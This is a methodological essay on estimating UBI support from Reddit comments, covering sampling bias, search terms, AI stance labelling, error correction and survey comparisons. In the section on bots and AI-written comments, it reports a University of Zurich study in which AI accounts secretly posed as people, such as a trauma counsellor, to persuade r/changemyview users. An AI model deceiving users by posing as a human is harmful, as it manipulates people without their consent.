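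Even estimates of how many Americans use Reddit vary by survey. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put the share at 45% in the summer of 2025. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, reported 26% from a Pew survey earlier that year. Verasight recruited part of its panel online, while nearly half of Pew's respondents filled in a paper questionnaire. People who can be recruited online probably use more websites than average, so Pew's figure is likely more accurate.

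American surveys also leave out most of Reddit's audience. About 57% of visitors came from outside the United States in late 2025, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Reddit statistics user totals facts 2026*, which draws on Reddit's annual report. Gallup found much higher support for UBI in Britain and Canada than in the United States, and r/canada is among the ten subreddits with the most UBI comments. A growing share of Canadian comments could therefore raise the average support measured on Reddit.

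### Who writes

Most people who visit Reddit on a given day only read. Reddit reported that users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day. It told investors that the site had an average of 121.4 million daily visitors in the last quarter of that year. At most, then, about one visitor in ten wrote anything on an average day, and the true share must be lower because some people write many comments a day. Over several months, though, a larger share of visitors will have written at least once.

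People who write about UBI are a smaller group still, and a few of them may write much of the discussion. Kim and colleagues' collection averages 3.6 comments per author, but participation could still be very unequal. If 90% of the 340,000 authors had written one comment each, the other 34,000 would have averaged about 27 each and written three-quarters of the collection. No study of Reddit seems to have measured how unequal participation in the UBI discussion is.

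The subreddits where people comment suggest who is most eager to write. Ten of the 9,827 subreddits supplied 42.4% of the comments. One is r/BasicIncome, which is devoted to the policy, another is for supporters of Andrew Yang's campaign, and a third is r/antiwork, where many users want to work less or not at all. The other seven are r/canada and forums about the future, politics, economics, news and general questions, and none of the ten exists to oppose UBI.

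This suggests that supporters comment more readily than opponents, as in the example. The evidence is inconclusive because opponents also argue in r/BasicIncome, and supporters may gather in a few places while opponents are spread across many. Recalculating the average without r/BasicIncome and the Yang forum would show how much the average depends on places where supporters meet. It would not remove the bias, since enthusiasts also write in r/politics.

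### Moderation and votes

Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and can remove comments that break its rules. In the second half of 2025, moderators, Reddit's staff and the users themselves removed 154 million posts and comments, equal to 7% of the number written in that period. Moderators removed more than 81 million of them, some only because they were off topic or badly formatted. Automated tools handled 68.6% of the moderators' removals.

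Removals change the balance of opinion only if they affect one side more than the other. In the first example, moderators removed opposed comments at three times the rate of supportive ones, yet this raised the supportive share by less than two percentage points. Moderation could matter more in a single forum with strict rules, but across the site it probably affects the balance much less than who chooses to comment.

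Readers can also vote comments up or down. Reddit often shows popular comments first and collapses very unpopular ones, so a researcher who reads only the top comments will mostly see what the majority in that forum likes. Some votes are fake, and Reddit cancels about two million of these a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*.

A keyword search avoids this problem because it finds comments whatever their score. But it can't find comments that people never wrote because they expected to be voted down. Someone who opposes UBI has little to gain by saying so in a forum full of Yang's supporters.

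### What the search terms catch

A good search has high precision (most of the comments it finds are relevant) and high recall (it finds most of the relevant comments). Kim and colleagues searched for "basic income" in any capitalization and "UBI" in capitals only. This returned 1.39 million comments, some of them about video games, because players also shorten the name of the games company Ubisoft to "UBI".

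The researchers removed every comment that contained "Ubisoft". In six subreddits where "UBI" was unlikely to mean basic income, such as r/Rainbow6 and r/forhonor, they kept only comments that spelled out "basic income". They also removed comments in which "UBI" was part of a longer word, comments from eight bots, and all comments from before 2014. These steps removed about 12% of the comments, leaving 1.22 million.

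After this cleaning, fewer than 1% of comments in a random sample of 500 were unrelated to UBI. In a second sample, which gave small subreddits as much weight as large ones, fewer than 6% were unrelated.

Neither check measured recall. The search misses comments that use "ubi" in lowercase, "guaranteed income" or "Freedom Dividend" unless they also contain one of the search terms. It also misses comments asking for "free money from robots" by people who may never have heard of UBI. Such comments would be especially useful for studying attitudes toward automation, because they show which remedies people think of without borrowing an existing proposal.

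The search also misses replies that don't name the policy. "And who is going to pay for that?" is clearly about UBI if it answers a comment that recommends UBI, but it contains neither search term. People have to name the policy when they bring it up, but someone objecting in a reply can just write "that". If supporters usually bring it up, the search will miss more opposition than support. But supporters write replies like "exactly" too, and nobody has measured which side's comments are missed more often.

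Kim and colleagues considered two ways to widen their search. The first was to include the whole discussion under any post or comment that mentioned UBI, but the conversations soon drifted off topic. Under an article about the Pope calling for UBI and a shorter working day, for example, some users discussed only the retirement of bishops. The second was to also search for the words most characteristic of the comments they already had, but these included "people", "income" and "work", which would have brought in comments on almost anything.

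The search terms were chosen for precision, which is reasonable for a study of the UBI debate, but the number of relevant comments they missed is unknown. This could be estimated by drawing a few thousand random comments from a forum such as r/Futurology, reading each one together with the comment it answers, and counting how many of those about UBI the search terms would have missed. Doing this separately for supportive and opposed comments would also show whether the search favours one side.

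### Bots and AI-written comments

Some comments come from bots and do not express anyone's opinion. Kim and colleagues removed eight bots, which were easy to recognise because they had names like AutoModerator and did routine jobs such as posting summaries. Bots that pose as people are harder to find. The data end before the release of ChatGPT, so AI-written comments can hardly have affected the results, but anyone who repeats the study on recent comments will have to consider them.

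The best evidence up to 2024 suggests that AI-written comments were rare in political discussion. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran an AI-text detector on comments from 51 large subreddits. In r/politics, one of the main sources of UBI comments, the share flagged peaked at 1.28% in September 2023. About 2% of active users posted all the flagged comments.

These figures are probably too low. La Cava and colleagues counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector's confidence was at least 99%, and lowering this threshold to 95% doubled the estimate. They also left out comments shorter than 250 tokens (words or parts of words), about three-quarters of all comments.

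More recent data point to more AI-written text, though mainly in posts. In 2026, Pangram, which sells AI detection, analysed what users of its browser extension saw on five sites over two months. Roughly one in ten Reddit posts longer than 250 words was AI-written, but comments were far less likely to be, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Pangram's chief executive considers the figures a lower bound, because people who install a detector probably avoid AI-written text. But the company benefits commercially if the problem looks large.

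Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared comments from before ChatGPT with comments from 2024 and 2025. They found no sign that AI-written comments had increased more in advice forums than in hobby forums. This comparison can't detect an equal increase in both, so it doesn't show how common AI-written comments are. One of their two detectors also could not reliably tell AI-written comments from human ones.

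If only a small share of comments are AI-written, they can't change measured support for UBI by much. If 2% of UBI comments were AI-written and all took the same side, removing them would change the supportive share by at most two percentage points. At 10%, the limit would be ten points. These shares are averages for large parts of the site, though, and an organised campaign about one policy could produce a much higher share on that subject.

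Researchers at the University of Zurich have shown how such a campaign might work. Over about four months, they used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments in the debating forum r/changemyview without telling its users, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A campaign of this size, about 450 comments a month, would have made up less than 4% of Kim and colleagues' collection, which averages about 12,000 UBI comments a month, but it could have dominated the discussion in a small forum.

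Reddit now requires automated accounts to register and carry a label, but this identifies only the bots whose owners comply. Users can also hide their posting history, and PPC Land reports that moderators have seen bot farms do this to avoid detection.

Deleting every comment that an AI detector flags would create a new bias if the detector makes more mistakes with some people's writing. In an experiment reported in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector flagged 1.9% of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users, though some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written. Ibrahim and Zaki cite earlier evidence that detectors are also biased against non-native speakers of English. Removing so few posts would barely change the measured average support for UBI, but a stricter filter could remove many more genuine comments.

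### Getting the data

Researchers have mostly collected Reddit comments from archives run by third parties. Kim and colleagues and La Cava and colleagues both used Pushshift, which for years copied nearly everything on the site. In 2023, Reddit began charging for heavy use of its data and ended Pushshift's general access. A successor, Arctic Shift, has kept recent comments available, and Ibrahim and Zaki used it to collect samples up to November 2025.

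Using an unofficial archive of Reddit comments may conflict with Reddit's rules. The company prohibits collecting its data without explicit permission and bars apps from keeping copies of comments that users have deleted. A study that depends on such an archive could become impossible to repeat if the archive closed.

The rule on deletion protects users, but it also changes the data. Two researchers who run the same search a year apart and leave out deleted comments will get different comments. If people are more likely to delete a comment after others mock it, or after they change their mind, the later collection will contain too few unpopular and abandoned opinions. Repeating the UBI study today might give a different average for 2016 than Kim and colleagues found, even with the same search terms and classification method.

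### Counting comments or counting authors

Kim and colleagues gave every comment equal weight, so someone who wrote fifty comments counted fifty times as much as someone who wrote one. The alternative is to average each commenter's comments first, then average across commenters. In the first example, this lowers the supportive share from 80% to 71%, because it no longer matters that supporters write five comments each and opponents three.

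The difference can be much larger when one person writes most of the comments. If one supporter writes 91 comments and nine opponents write one each, 91% of the comments are supportive but only 10% of the authors are.

The better method depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what Reddit users read about UBI should count comments, perhaps giving more weight to those that many people see. Counting authors is better for learning what commenters think, and usually for comparing the result with a poll, which counts each person once.

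Counting authors instead of comments also has problems. One person can use several accounts, and a bot farm with a hundred accounts gains influence. Most authors may have written only one or two comments about UBI, so one misread joke could decide how a researcher classifies them. Calculating the result by author and by comment would at least show how much the most active users affect it.

Neither method includes people who wrote nothing. In the example, supporters are 45% of the population but 71% of those who commented, because they were three times as likely to comment.

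### Why weighting does not solve the problem

Pollsters deal with some kinds of selection by weighting. If graduates are 40% of the population but 60% of a sample, each graduate's answer counts as two-thirds of an answer, and everyone else's counts as one and a half. Gottfried and Park describe how Pew adjusted its 2025 survey to match census figures for combinations of characteristics such as age, sex, education and race.

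Weighting Reddit comments in the same way would require similar facts about each commenter, but most accounts are anonymous. Some people mention their age or job, but they may differ from those who don't. Software could guess such characteristics from a user's writing or favourite subreddits, but wrong guesses would make the weights wrong. Kim and colleagues' community scores don't supply these facts, because they describe whole subreddits rather than individual users.

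Even perfect information about commenters' age and education would not be enough to correct the estimate. Suppose that half of the 1,000 people in the example are graduates, and that graduates and non-graduates have the same level of support and the same commenting rates. Supporters then make up 71% of the commenters in each group, so the average is 71% however a researcher weights the two groups.

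Weighting fails for online comments because the opinion itself makes people more likely to comment. Surveys can have this problem too, since only 29% of the households in Pew's 2025 sample took part. But people deciding whether to answer a general survey rarely know it will ask about UBI, whereas people who comment on UBI usually do so because they have something to say about it.

A researcher who knew the commenting rates could correct for them. Dividing the 27 supporters who commented by 6% and the 11 opponents by 2% gives the original 450 supporters and 550 opponents. To estimate those rates, a pollster could ask a random sample of people what they think of UBI and whether they have written about it online. At the rates in the example, only 38 of 1,000 respondents would have written about it, so the estimates would be very rough. The pollster would also have already measured support for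 UBI directly.

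## Reading a comment's stance: labels, models and their errors

After collecting every relevant comment, a researcher must still decide which ones support UBI. Software does most of this classification, and its mistakes can distort the result even if the commenters are perfectly representative.

### Comments that are hard to classify

The comments in this table are invented, but each illustrates a common problem.

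| Comment | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Sure, UBI for everyone. Who needs nurses anyway?" | The writer is sarcastic and opposes UBI in words that sound like support |
| "Would people on UBI still collect the rubbish?" | The question could be an objection or plain curiosity |
| "UBI is fine if it replaces all other benefits. Yang's version is a disaster." | The writer supports one kind of UBI and opposes another |
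| "Once the robots arrive we will need UBI, like it or not." | The writer predicts that UBI will be necessary but does not say it is a good thing |
| "UBI in a nutshell. Thank you." | The meaning depends on whether the comment above it praises or mocks UBI |

People disagree about the stance of such comments too. One comment in Kim and colleagues' collection warned workers in repetitive jobs that their work would disappear, and told them to "beg for Universal Basic Income as soon as possible". Two of the three people who labelled it chose neutral, and the other chose supportive.

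Togay, Kunneman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction*, measured this kind of disagreement in r/NeutralPolitics, a strictly moderated political forum. They trained three research assistants for three weeks, then had two of them label each of 1,084 comments. The two readers agreed on what the comment was about in 568 cases, but disagreed about its stance in 32% of those, usually with one of them choosing neutral. In 6% of the 568, one reader saw support and the other saw opposition. A model's "accuracy" is therefore how often it agrees with particular readers, and no model can agree with all of them when they disagree with each other.

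### Why tone is a poor substitute

Some researchers measure sentiment and treat it as stance. The simplest software looks up each word's score in a dictionary and averages the scores across the text. In an example from *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025), "good" scores 0.7 and "very" multiplies the next word's score by 1.15, so "very good" scores 0.805.

Such a program would probably rate "UBI is a great idea if you love inflation" as positive because of the words "great" and "love", although the writer opposes UBI. Better software might detect the sarcasm, but even a program that recognised tone perfectly would misclassify the stance of many comments about automation, because people who want UBI as a remedy for job losses tend to write about layoffs and fear.

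### How the Reddit study labelled its comments

Kim and colleagues measured stance directly by giving GPT-4 each comment, along with the post or comment it answered, and asking for the commenter's attitude towards UBI. GPT-4 had to choose neutral unless the commenter explicitly gave a personal opinion. A fact that only implied one was not enough, so "UBI would cost three trillion dollars a year" would count as neutral even if the writer meant it as an objection. Questions also counted as neutral. One of the researchers' examples is "Why do you say UBI is immoral?", which sounds more like a supporter than an opponent.

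This rule reduces guesswork, but it probably leaves out many people who think automation will make UBI unavoidable. A strict reader would label "We will need it" neutral because it is a prediction.

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used different rules when they had a language model classify 798 Reddit posts about data centres. They counted a post as against data centres if it raised concerns about water, electricity, costs or health, or reported the rejection of a project, and as in favour if it mentioned a benefit. They found 31% of posts against, 12% in favour and 57% without a stance. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, many of the posts that only raised a concern or reported news would have been neutral.

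The choice of rule can also change a trend. The following example uses invented numbers for 100 comments in each of two years.

| Type of comment | Year 1 | Year 2 | Label if only explicit opinions count | Label if implied opinions also count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says UBI is a good idea | 30 | 30 | Supportive | Supportive |
| Says we will need UBI | 15 | 25 | Neutral | Supportive |
| Says UBI is a bad idea | 10 | 10 | Against | Against |
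| States a cost or problem | 20 | 20 | Neutral | Against |
| Anything else | 25 | 15 | Neutral | Neutral |

The average stance is 0.20 in both years if only explicit opinions count, but it rises from 0.15 to 0.25 if implied opinions count too. The two rules measure different things, so neither result is a mistake. But a reader who sees only the average can't tell that the rise came entirely from people predicting that UBI will be necessary.

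RoBERTa-large, the smaller model that labelled the whole collection, learned the task only from GPT-4's 10,000 labels, so it could reproduce GPT-4's mistakes. Kim and colleagues do not say whether they also gave it the text that each comment answered. Without that text, it would have had little chance of labelling a reply like "UBI in a nutshell" correctly.

### How accurate the labels were

To test the models, one researcher labelled 100 random comments by hand, and two others checked 20 of them. They discarded five comments that were not about UBI, which left 95.

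| Result on the 95 comments | GPT-4 | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 73 (76.8%) | 58 (61.1%) |
| Margin of error | about 9 points | about 10 points |
| Errors that swapped support and opposition | 2 | 6 |
| Errors that involved the neutral label | 20 | 31 |

The final model's accuracy of 61.1% has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.611 × 0.389 / 95), or 9.8 percentage points, so its accuracy on the whole collection could plausibly be from 51% to 71%. Random guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time.

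Few of the errors swapped support and opposition, which is reassuring because a swap changes a comment's score by two points, while confusing either side with neutral changes it by one. Some of the errors may also have been reasonable readings of ambiguous comments.

Small errors still matter if most of them go in the same direction. If all 37 of the final model's errors had made comments look more supportive than they were, the average stance would have been too high by (31 + 2 × 6) / 95, or 0.45, and the measured average never rose above 0.5. If the errors balanced out, the average would have been about right. The second case is probably closer to the truth because a model rarely errs in only one direction, but Kim and colleagues do not report the direction of the errors.

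The number of discarded comments, five, is also a little odd, because fewer than 1% of the 500 comments in the researchers' earlier check were unrelated to UBI. At that rate, fewer than one in 200 random samples of 100 comments would contain five or more unrelated ones. The readers were probably stricter in the second check about what counted as being about UBI.

The topic labels were less accurate than the stance labels. The F1 score, a common measure of accuracy for such labels, combines precision and recall and equals 1 if every label is right. The final topic model scored 0.45 when every label counted equally and 0.40 when every topic counted equally. The initial, simpler word-based method scored 0.42 and 0.39, so adding two more models improved the results only slightly. With 16 possible labels and up to four per comment, these scores are far better than chance, but many comments must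 have been assigned the wrong topic.

The poor topic labels weaken the study's finding that changes in which topics people discussed explain almost none of the trend in stance. Putting comments under the wrong topics makes the topics' average stances look more alike, and the more alike they look, the less a change in the topics' shares appears to affect the overall average. Changes in topic may therefore explain more of the trend than the study found.

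### Correcting a yes-or-no label

If a model's error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. The calculation is simplest with only two labels, such as supportive and not supportive. The true-positive rate is the share of supportive comments that the model labels as supportive. The false-positive rate is the share of all other comments that it wrongly labels as supportive. The share of comments that the model labels as supportive is then

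observed share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the true-positive rate is 70%, the false-positive rate is 15%, and the model labels 40% of comments as supportive. The true share of supportive comments is (40 − 15) / (70 − 15), or about 45%.

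The same errors make changes look smaller. If the true share rises from 40% to 50%, the observed share rises from 37% to 42.5%, so a ten-point rise appears as 5.5 points. If the Reddit classifier's error rates were stable, support probably fell more steeply between 2016 and 2019 than the published average did.

With three labels, the correction requires a table of how often the model mistakes each true label for each of the others. Kim and colleagues do not publish one, so readers cannot correct the average themselves.

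A small test sample also makes the correction unreliable. If 40 of the hand-labelled comments are supportive and the model finds 70% of them, the margin of error for that true-positive rate is about 14 percentage points, giving a range of 56% to 84%. An observed share of 40% would be corrected to 61% at the low end of that range and to 36% at the high end.

### When error rates differ between years or communities

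The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same. Suppose 40% of comments are supportive in both 2016 and 2020, but sarcasm becomes more common and the false-positive rate rises from 15% to 25%. The observed share then rises from 37% to 43%, although support has not changed. If a researcher corrects both years with the 2016 rates, the result is 40% in 2016 and 51% in 2020, so the correction increases the false rise from six points to eleven.

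Error rates on Reddit probably changed, because Yang's campaign brought new slogans and jokes and the pandemic led people to compare UBI with relief payments. Error rates probably also differ between communities. Members of r/BasicIncome may state their views plainly, while people in a general forum may joke more. Part of the gap between older and newer cohorts, or between more and less affluent communities, could therefore reflect how people write rather than what they think.

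The 95 test comments are too few to settle this, averaging fewer than three for each of the 34 quarters. Labelling 400 comments from each of 2016 and 2019 by hand would reveal a difference of more than about seven points in accuracy between the two years.

The model's accuracy on comments about automation deserves a separate check. These comments probably contain more predictions than comments about taxes do, so the model may confuse support with neutrality more often. A comparison of stance between the two topics would then be biased, even if the model's average accuracy were good.

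### How well newer models read stance

In the r/NeutralPolitics study, Togay and colleagues tested 21 models on 200 comments. The best models agreed with human labels more often than GPT-4 did in the UBI study. OpenAI's o3 labelled 87% of stances correctly when its prompt included examples and definitions, and 85% without them. Several other large models scored between 80% and 84% without examples or definitions, while the smallest models did much worse.

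The models would probably score lower than this on ordinary comments. The 200 test comments were drawn from those that both human readers had labeled the same way, and an expert had confirmed the labels, so the most ambiguous comments were missing. But the leading models of late 2026 are newer than the ones tested and may do better.

Including the surrounding discussion in the prompt raised the accuracy of one version of Llama, Meta's family of models, from 78% to 84%, but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 81% to 79%. The extra text helps clarify what a reply means, but it also contains other opinions that a model can mistake for the commenter's own.

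A model with good average accuracy can still do very poorly on difficult texts. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) scores tweets by how much a reader has to infer, for example because the writer is ironic, does not name the subject or is answering someone else. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly classified 86% of one large group of easy tweets but only 38% of a group of hard ones. It tended to label too many of the easier tweets as opposed, and it usually labelled the hardest as taking no stance.

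Niu and Zhang also tried 15 ways of improving the results on the hardest tweets, including asking for more reasoning, looking up facts in Wikipedia and having several models debate the answer. Often these only replaced one error with another. Prompts that told the model to look for implied opinions made it miss fewer opinions but find more that weren't there, while prompts that urged caution had the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues used a cautious prompt, so GPT-4 may have labelled many indirect opinions as neutral, which would make both support and opposition look less common than they were.

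Training a model on human labels may work better than writing a more elaborate prompt. Griswold and colleagues compared dictionaries, smaller trained models and GPT models on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Models trained on hand-scored tweets were consistently the most accurate, and their advantage was greatest when a tweet mentioned both men. Comments about UBI present the same difficulty, because people often praise or attack Yang, taxes and existing benefits in the same comment. The researchers set aside only 500 hand-scored tweets for training, so a similar effort would be feasible for UBI.

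Rare labels need particular care because most of them can be wrong even when the model is fairly accurate overall. Suppose that 10% of comments oppose UBI, and that a model finds 70% of these but also labels 10% of all other comments as opposed. Of every 100 comments, it will correctly label seven as opposed and wrongly label nine. Something similar may have happened in the data-centre study. The model agreed with human readers nearly as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of over 0.6 compared with 0.79). Yet when Koyama and colleagues looked for themes in the 96 posts it had labelled as favourable, they kept only 12, because the others either did not fit a theme or did not seem favourable.

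### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Most researchers want to compare groups or years, and even a model with good accuracy can lead to the wrong conclusion about how they differ. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often this happens. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published research, including stance detection, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain took more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They checked whether each conclusion matched the one from human labels.

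| Error with GPT-4o's labels | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% |

GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong conclusion 31% of the time when cases with and without a real difference were weighted equally. Labels from the smallest models did so about half the time. High accuracy reduced the risk but did not remove it. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

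A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. In 94% of cases where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70%.

Yet no style of prompt reliably reduced errors. Whether a prompt was detailed or brief, or included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. Changing the wording can change a conclusion, but it is hard to predict which wording will lead to the correct conclusion, so running several prompts and publishing all the results is more useful than searching for the best prompt.

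The 31% figure is not the probability that the Reddit study is wrong. Baumann and colleagues counted an error whenever a result crossed the usual threshold of statistical significance, even if the estimate had barely changed, and errors were most common near that threshold. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, a comparison researchers would not always want to make.

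Their results are still a warning for anyone who studies very large collections, because adding comments reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to the model. With 100,000 comments in each of two groups, chance alone would rarely produce a gap in average stance of more than about 0.006, so almost any difference will be statistically significant, including one that exists only because the model makes more errors on one group.

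A simple test of the UBI study would be to label the same 10,000 comments with several models and prompts and compare the trends. If support fell from 2016 and recovered from 2019 with every model and prompt, the finding would not depend on GPT-4 or on one wording. The models could still make the same mistakes, so the test would not replace human labels.

### Combining model labels with human ones

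Statisticians have developed methods that use human labels to correct a model's average without assuming that the model is accurate. The best known are prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. As *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) explains, both compare human and model labels on the texts that have both, and use the difference to correct the estimate for the whole collection. For an average, the basic calculation has four steps:

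1. A model labels every comment, and the researcher calculates the average.
2. People label a random sample of the comments without seeing the model's labels.
3. For each comment in the sample, the researcher subtracts the model's score from the human score.
4. The researcher adds the average of these differences to the model's average.

Suppose the model's average stance for all 1.22 million comments is 0.35, and in a random sample of 1,000, human scores average 0.05 lower than the model's scores for the same comments. The corrected estimate is then 0.30.

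Design-based supervised learning also works when some comments are more likely than others to be in the human sample. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, replaces each label with

corrected score = model score + (*R* / *π*) × (human score − model score)

Here *R* is 1 if a person labelled the comment and 0 if not, and *π* is the comment's probability of being chosen for human labelling. If *π* is 1 in 1,000, each difference is counted a thousand times because it also represents comments that nobody read. A researcher can therefore sample small communities more heavily, as long as the probabilities are known and every comment has some chance of selection. The corrected scores are right on average even if the model is badly wrong.

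A bad model still makes the estimate less precise. The 95 test comments allow a rough calculation of how much precision the Reddit study could have gained, assuming that 45% of comments are supportive and 15% opposed, and that each model's errors balance out.

| Labels used, with 1,000 human labels in each case | Approximate margin of error for the average stance |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.044 |
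| Human labels and the final model's labels | ±0.047 |
| Human labels and GPT-4's labels for all comments | ±0.034 |

The final model's labels would add nothing to the human ones, because its scores differ from human scores about as much as human scores differ from each other. Adding GPT-4's labels would make 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,700. Some versions of these methods give an inaccurate model less weight, which prevents most of the loss but cannot produce a gain.

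Tests of these methods have given mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that design-based supervised learning, with only 25 human labels, produced confidence intervals that contained the true value more than 86% of the time in each of 17 tasks. That is good for so few labels, though short of the usual 95% target. Baumann and colleagues found that the corrections reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept the false positive rate to around 10%.

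The methods are now easy to use. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several free software packages, including dsl for the statistical program R. Getting good human labels is harder, and it matters because the correction moves the estimate towards the human readers' judgments. If the readers consistently mistake sarcasm for support, the corrected average will contain the same mistake. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) deals with this problem. At a minimum, two people should label each comment independently and report how often they disagree.

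Correcting a trend takes more work than correcting one average, because the errors may change over time. With 100 human labels in each of the 34 quarters, the margin of error for a single quarter would be about 0.11 even with GPT-4's labels, which is large for an average that stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. Concentrating the human labels on the turning points would be better. With 1,000 human labels from 2016 and 1,000 from 2019, the margin of error for the change between the two years would be about 0.05. At half a minute per comment, one person could label all 2,000 in about 17 hours.

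## Comparing online comments with surveys

Human labelers can correct a model's reading of a comment, but they may still be wrong about what its author thinks. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) tested this by comparing people's tweets with their survey answers. Later studies have mostly compared group-level results, such as the overall mood on Twitter and in a weekly poll. None of these studies covers UBI, but they suggest how far to trust the Reddit results.

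### What people tweet and what they tell a survey

Joseph and colleagues used an American online survey that ran from April 2020 to February 2021, with about 20,000 respondents in each round. Respondents answered questions about Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines, and 14% of them gave a Twitter account. The researchers labelled 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of these people as for, against or neutral.

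Readers almost never recognised the people who had given neutral answers in the survey. On vaccines, 44% of respondents gave neutral answers. Joseph and colleagues conclude that people tend to tweet once they have made up their minds, whereas a survey also reaches them while they are undecided.

Among people who took a side in the survey, tweets that seemed to oppose masks, vaccines or lockdowns, or to support Trump, matched the survey answer over 90% of the time. But about 30% of the people whose tweets seemed to favour masks or vaccines had opposed them in the survey, and about 25% of those whose tweets seemed to oppose Trump had backed him.

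The 30% figure overstates how often this would happen in an ordinary collection of tweets, because the researchers deliberately sampled similar numbers of mask supporters and opponents. In such a sample, a figure of 30% implies that readers mistook roughly 43% of opponents for supporters. In the full survey, 66% of respondents favoured masks and 15% opposed them. At those proportions, the same error rate would mean that only about 9% of apparent supporters were actually opponents, and it would raise measured support among those who took a side from 81% to 89%.

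Some of the mismatches came from people changing their minds. Many of the vaccine tweets were from people reporting that they had just been vaccinated, and some of them had earlier said in the survey that they would refuse. But changes of mind can't explain all the mismatches, because two survey answers from the same person agreed more often than a survey answer and a tweet the same length of time apart. When tweets and survey answers differed, the tweets consistently made people look more liberal. Twitter leaned left at the time, and some users may have avoided posting views that were unpopular there.

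Lockdowns were the hardest subject to label. For 61% of the tweets about them, neither reader was very confident, and the readers' agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.40. Parents who complained about teaching their children at home, for example, often still supported the lockdown. Comments about UBI are probably more like the tweets about lockdowns than the tweets about Trump, since a person can want the payment but object to the tax, the amount or the loss of other benefits.

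### When people keep quiet on Reddit

*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) surveyed members of twelve political subreddits and received 439 responses. The questions covered topics that members considered acceptable to discuss there but likely to cause disagreement. People who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority.

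In r/politics, 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal, but 74.4% of the links posted there led to liberal-leaning news sources. Self-censorship could produce a gap of this size. If the other members were half as likely to post as the liberals, liberals would write about 74% of the posts. The match may be a coincidence, though, because conservatives can link to liberal newspapers and some liberals post far more than others.

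If opponents of UBI feel outnumbered on Reddit and are reluctant to comment, the comments will overstate support. The same reluctance among supporters would understate it in a forum where most people seem to oppose UBI. Zhao and colleagues also found that members were more willing to share minority views in communities they considered diverse, and less willing where moderation was stricter. A change in a forum's rules could therefore change measured support for UBI without changing anyone's opinion.

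### Whether online totals follow the polls

Individual errors might cancel out in a large collection. Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, tested this with 13.6 million tweets by 21,576 British users over 35 weeks from November 2019. They trained a separate version of a language model on each week's tweets, gave each version YouGov's weekly question about mood, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They compared the changes in these probabilities with YouGov's results from about 2,000 adults a week.

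The model's estimates for *scared*, *sad*, *happy*, *frustrated*, *bored* and *energetic* rose and fell much as the survey results did. Its estimates for other moods matched the survey poorly, and *optimistic* tended to fall when it rose in the survey. An older method that classified each tweet separately had the same problem with optimism, so the cause is probably how people express optimism on Twitter, not the new model.

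Even the successful results are limited evidence that online comments can track opinion on a policy. The first lockdown caused large swings in mood within a few weeks, which are easier to detect than a slow change in views of welfare. Ahnert and colleagues also tested attitudes to the health service and to Boris Johnson as prime minister, but YouGov asked about these only monthly, which left nine points to compare. A correlation across nine points must be above about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The method also compares only the shape of the two trends, so it cannot estimate what percentage of people hold a view.

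Percentages estimated from online posts can be checked against election results. In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) had GPT-4o guess the age, sex, past vote and voting intention of about 1,050 users of X (formerly Twitter) from their profiles and posts. A statistical model then adjusted the results to match the American population. The final estimate, from October 2024, had the correct winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.).

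Only six states changed sides between 2020 and 2024, so repeating the 2020 result would have been right in 45, which makes the estimates' record less impressive. The estimated margins between the parties were typically off by 7.3 points, though by only about 3 in the seven swing states. Intervals that should have contained 90% of the true margins contained just 61%. On average, the estimates were 2.6 points too unfavourable to Trump.

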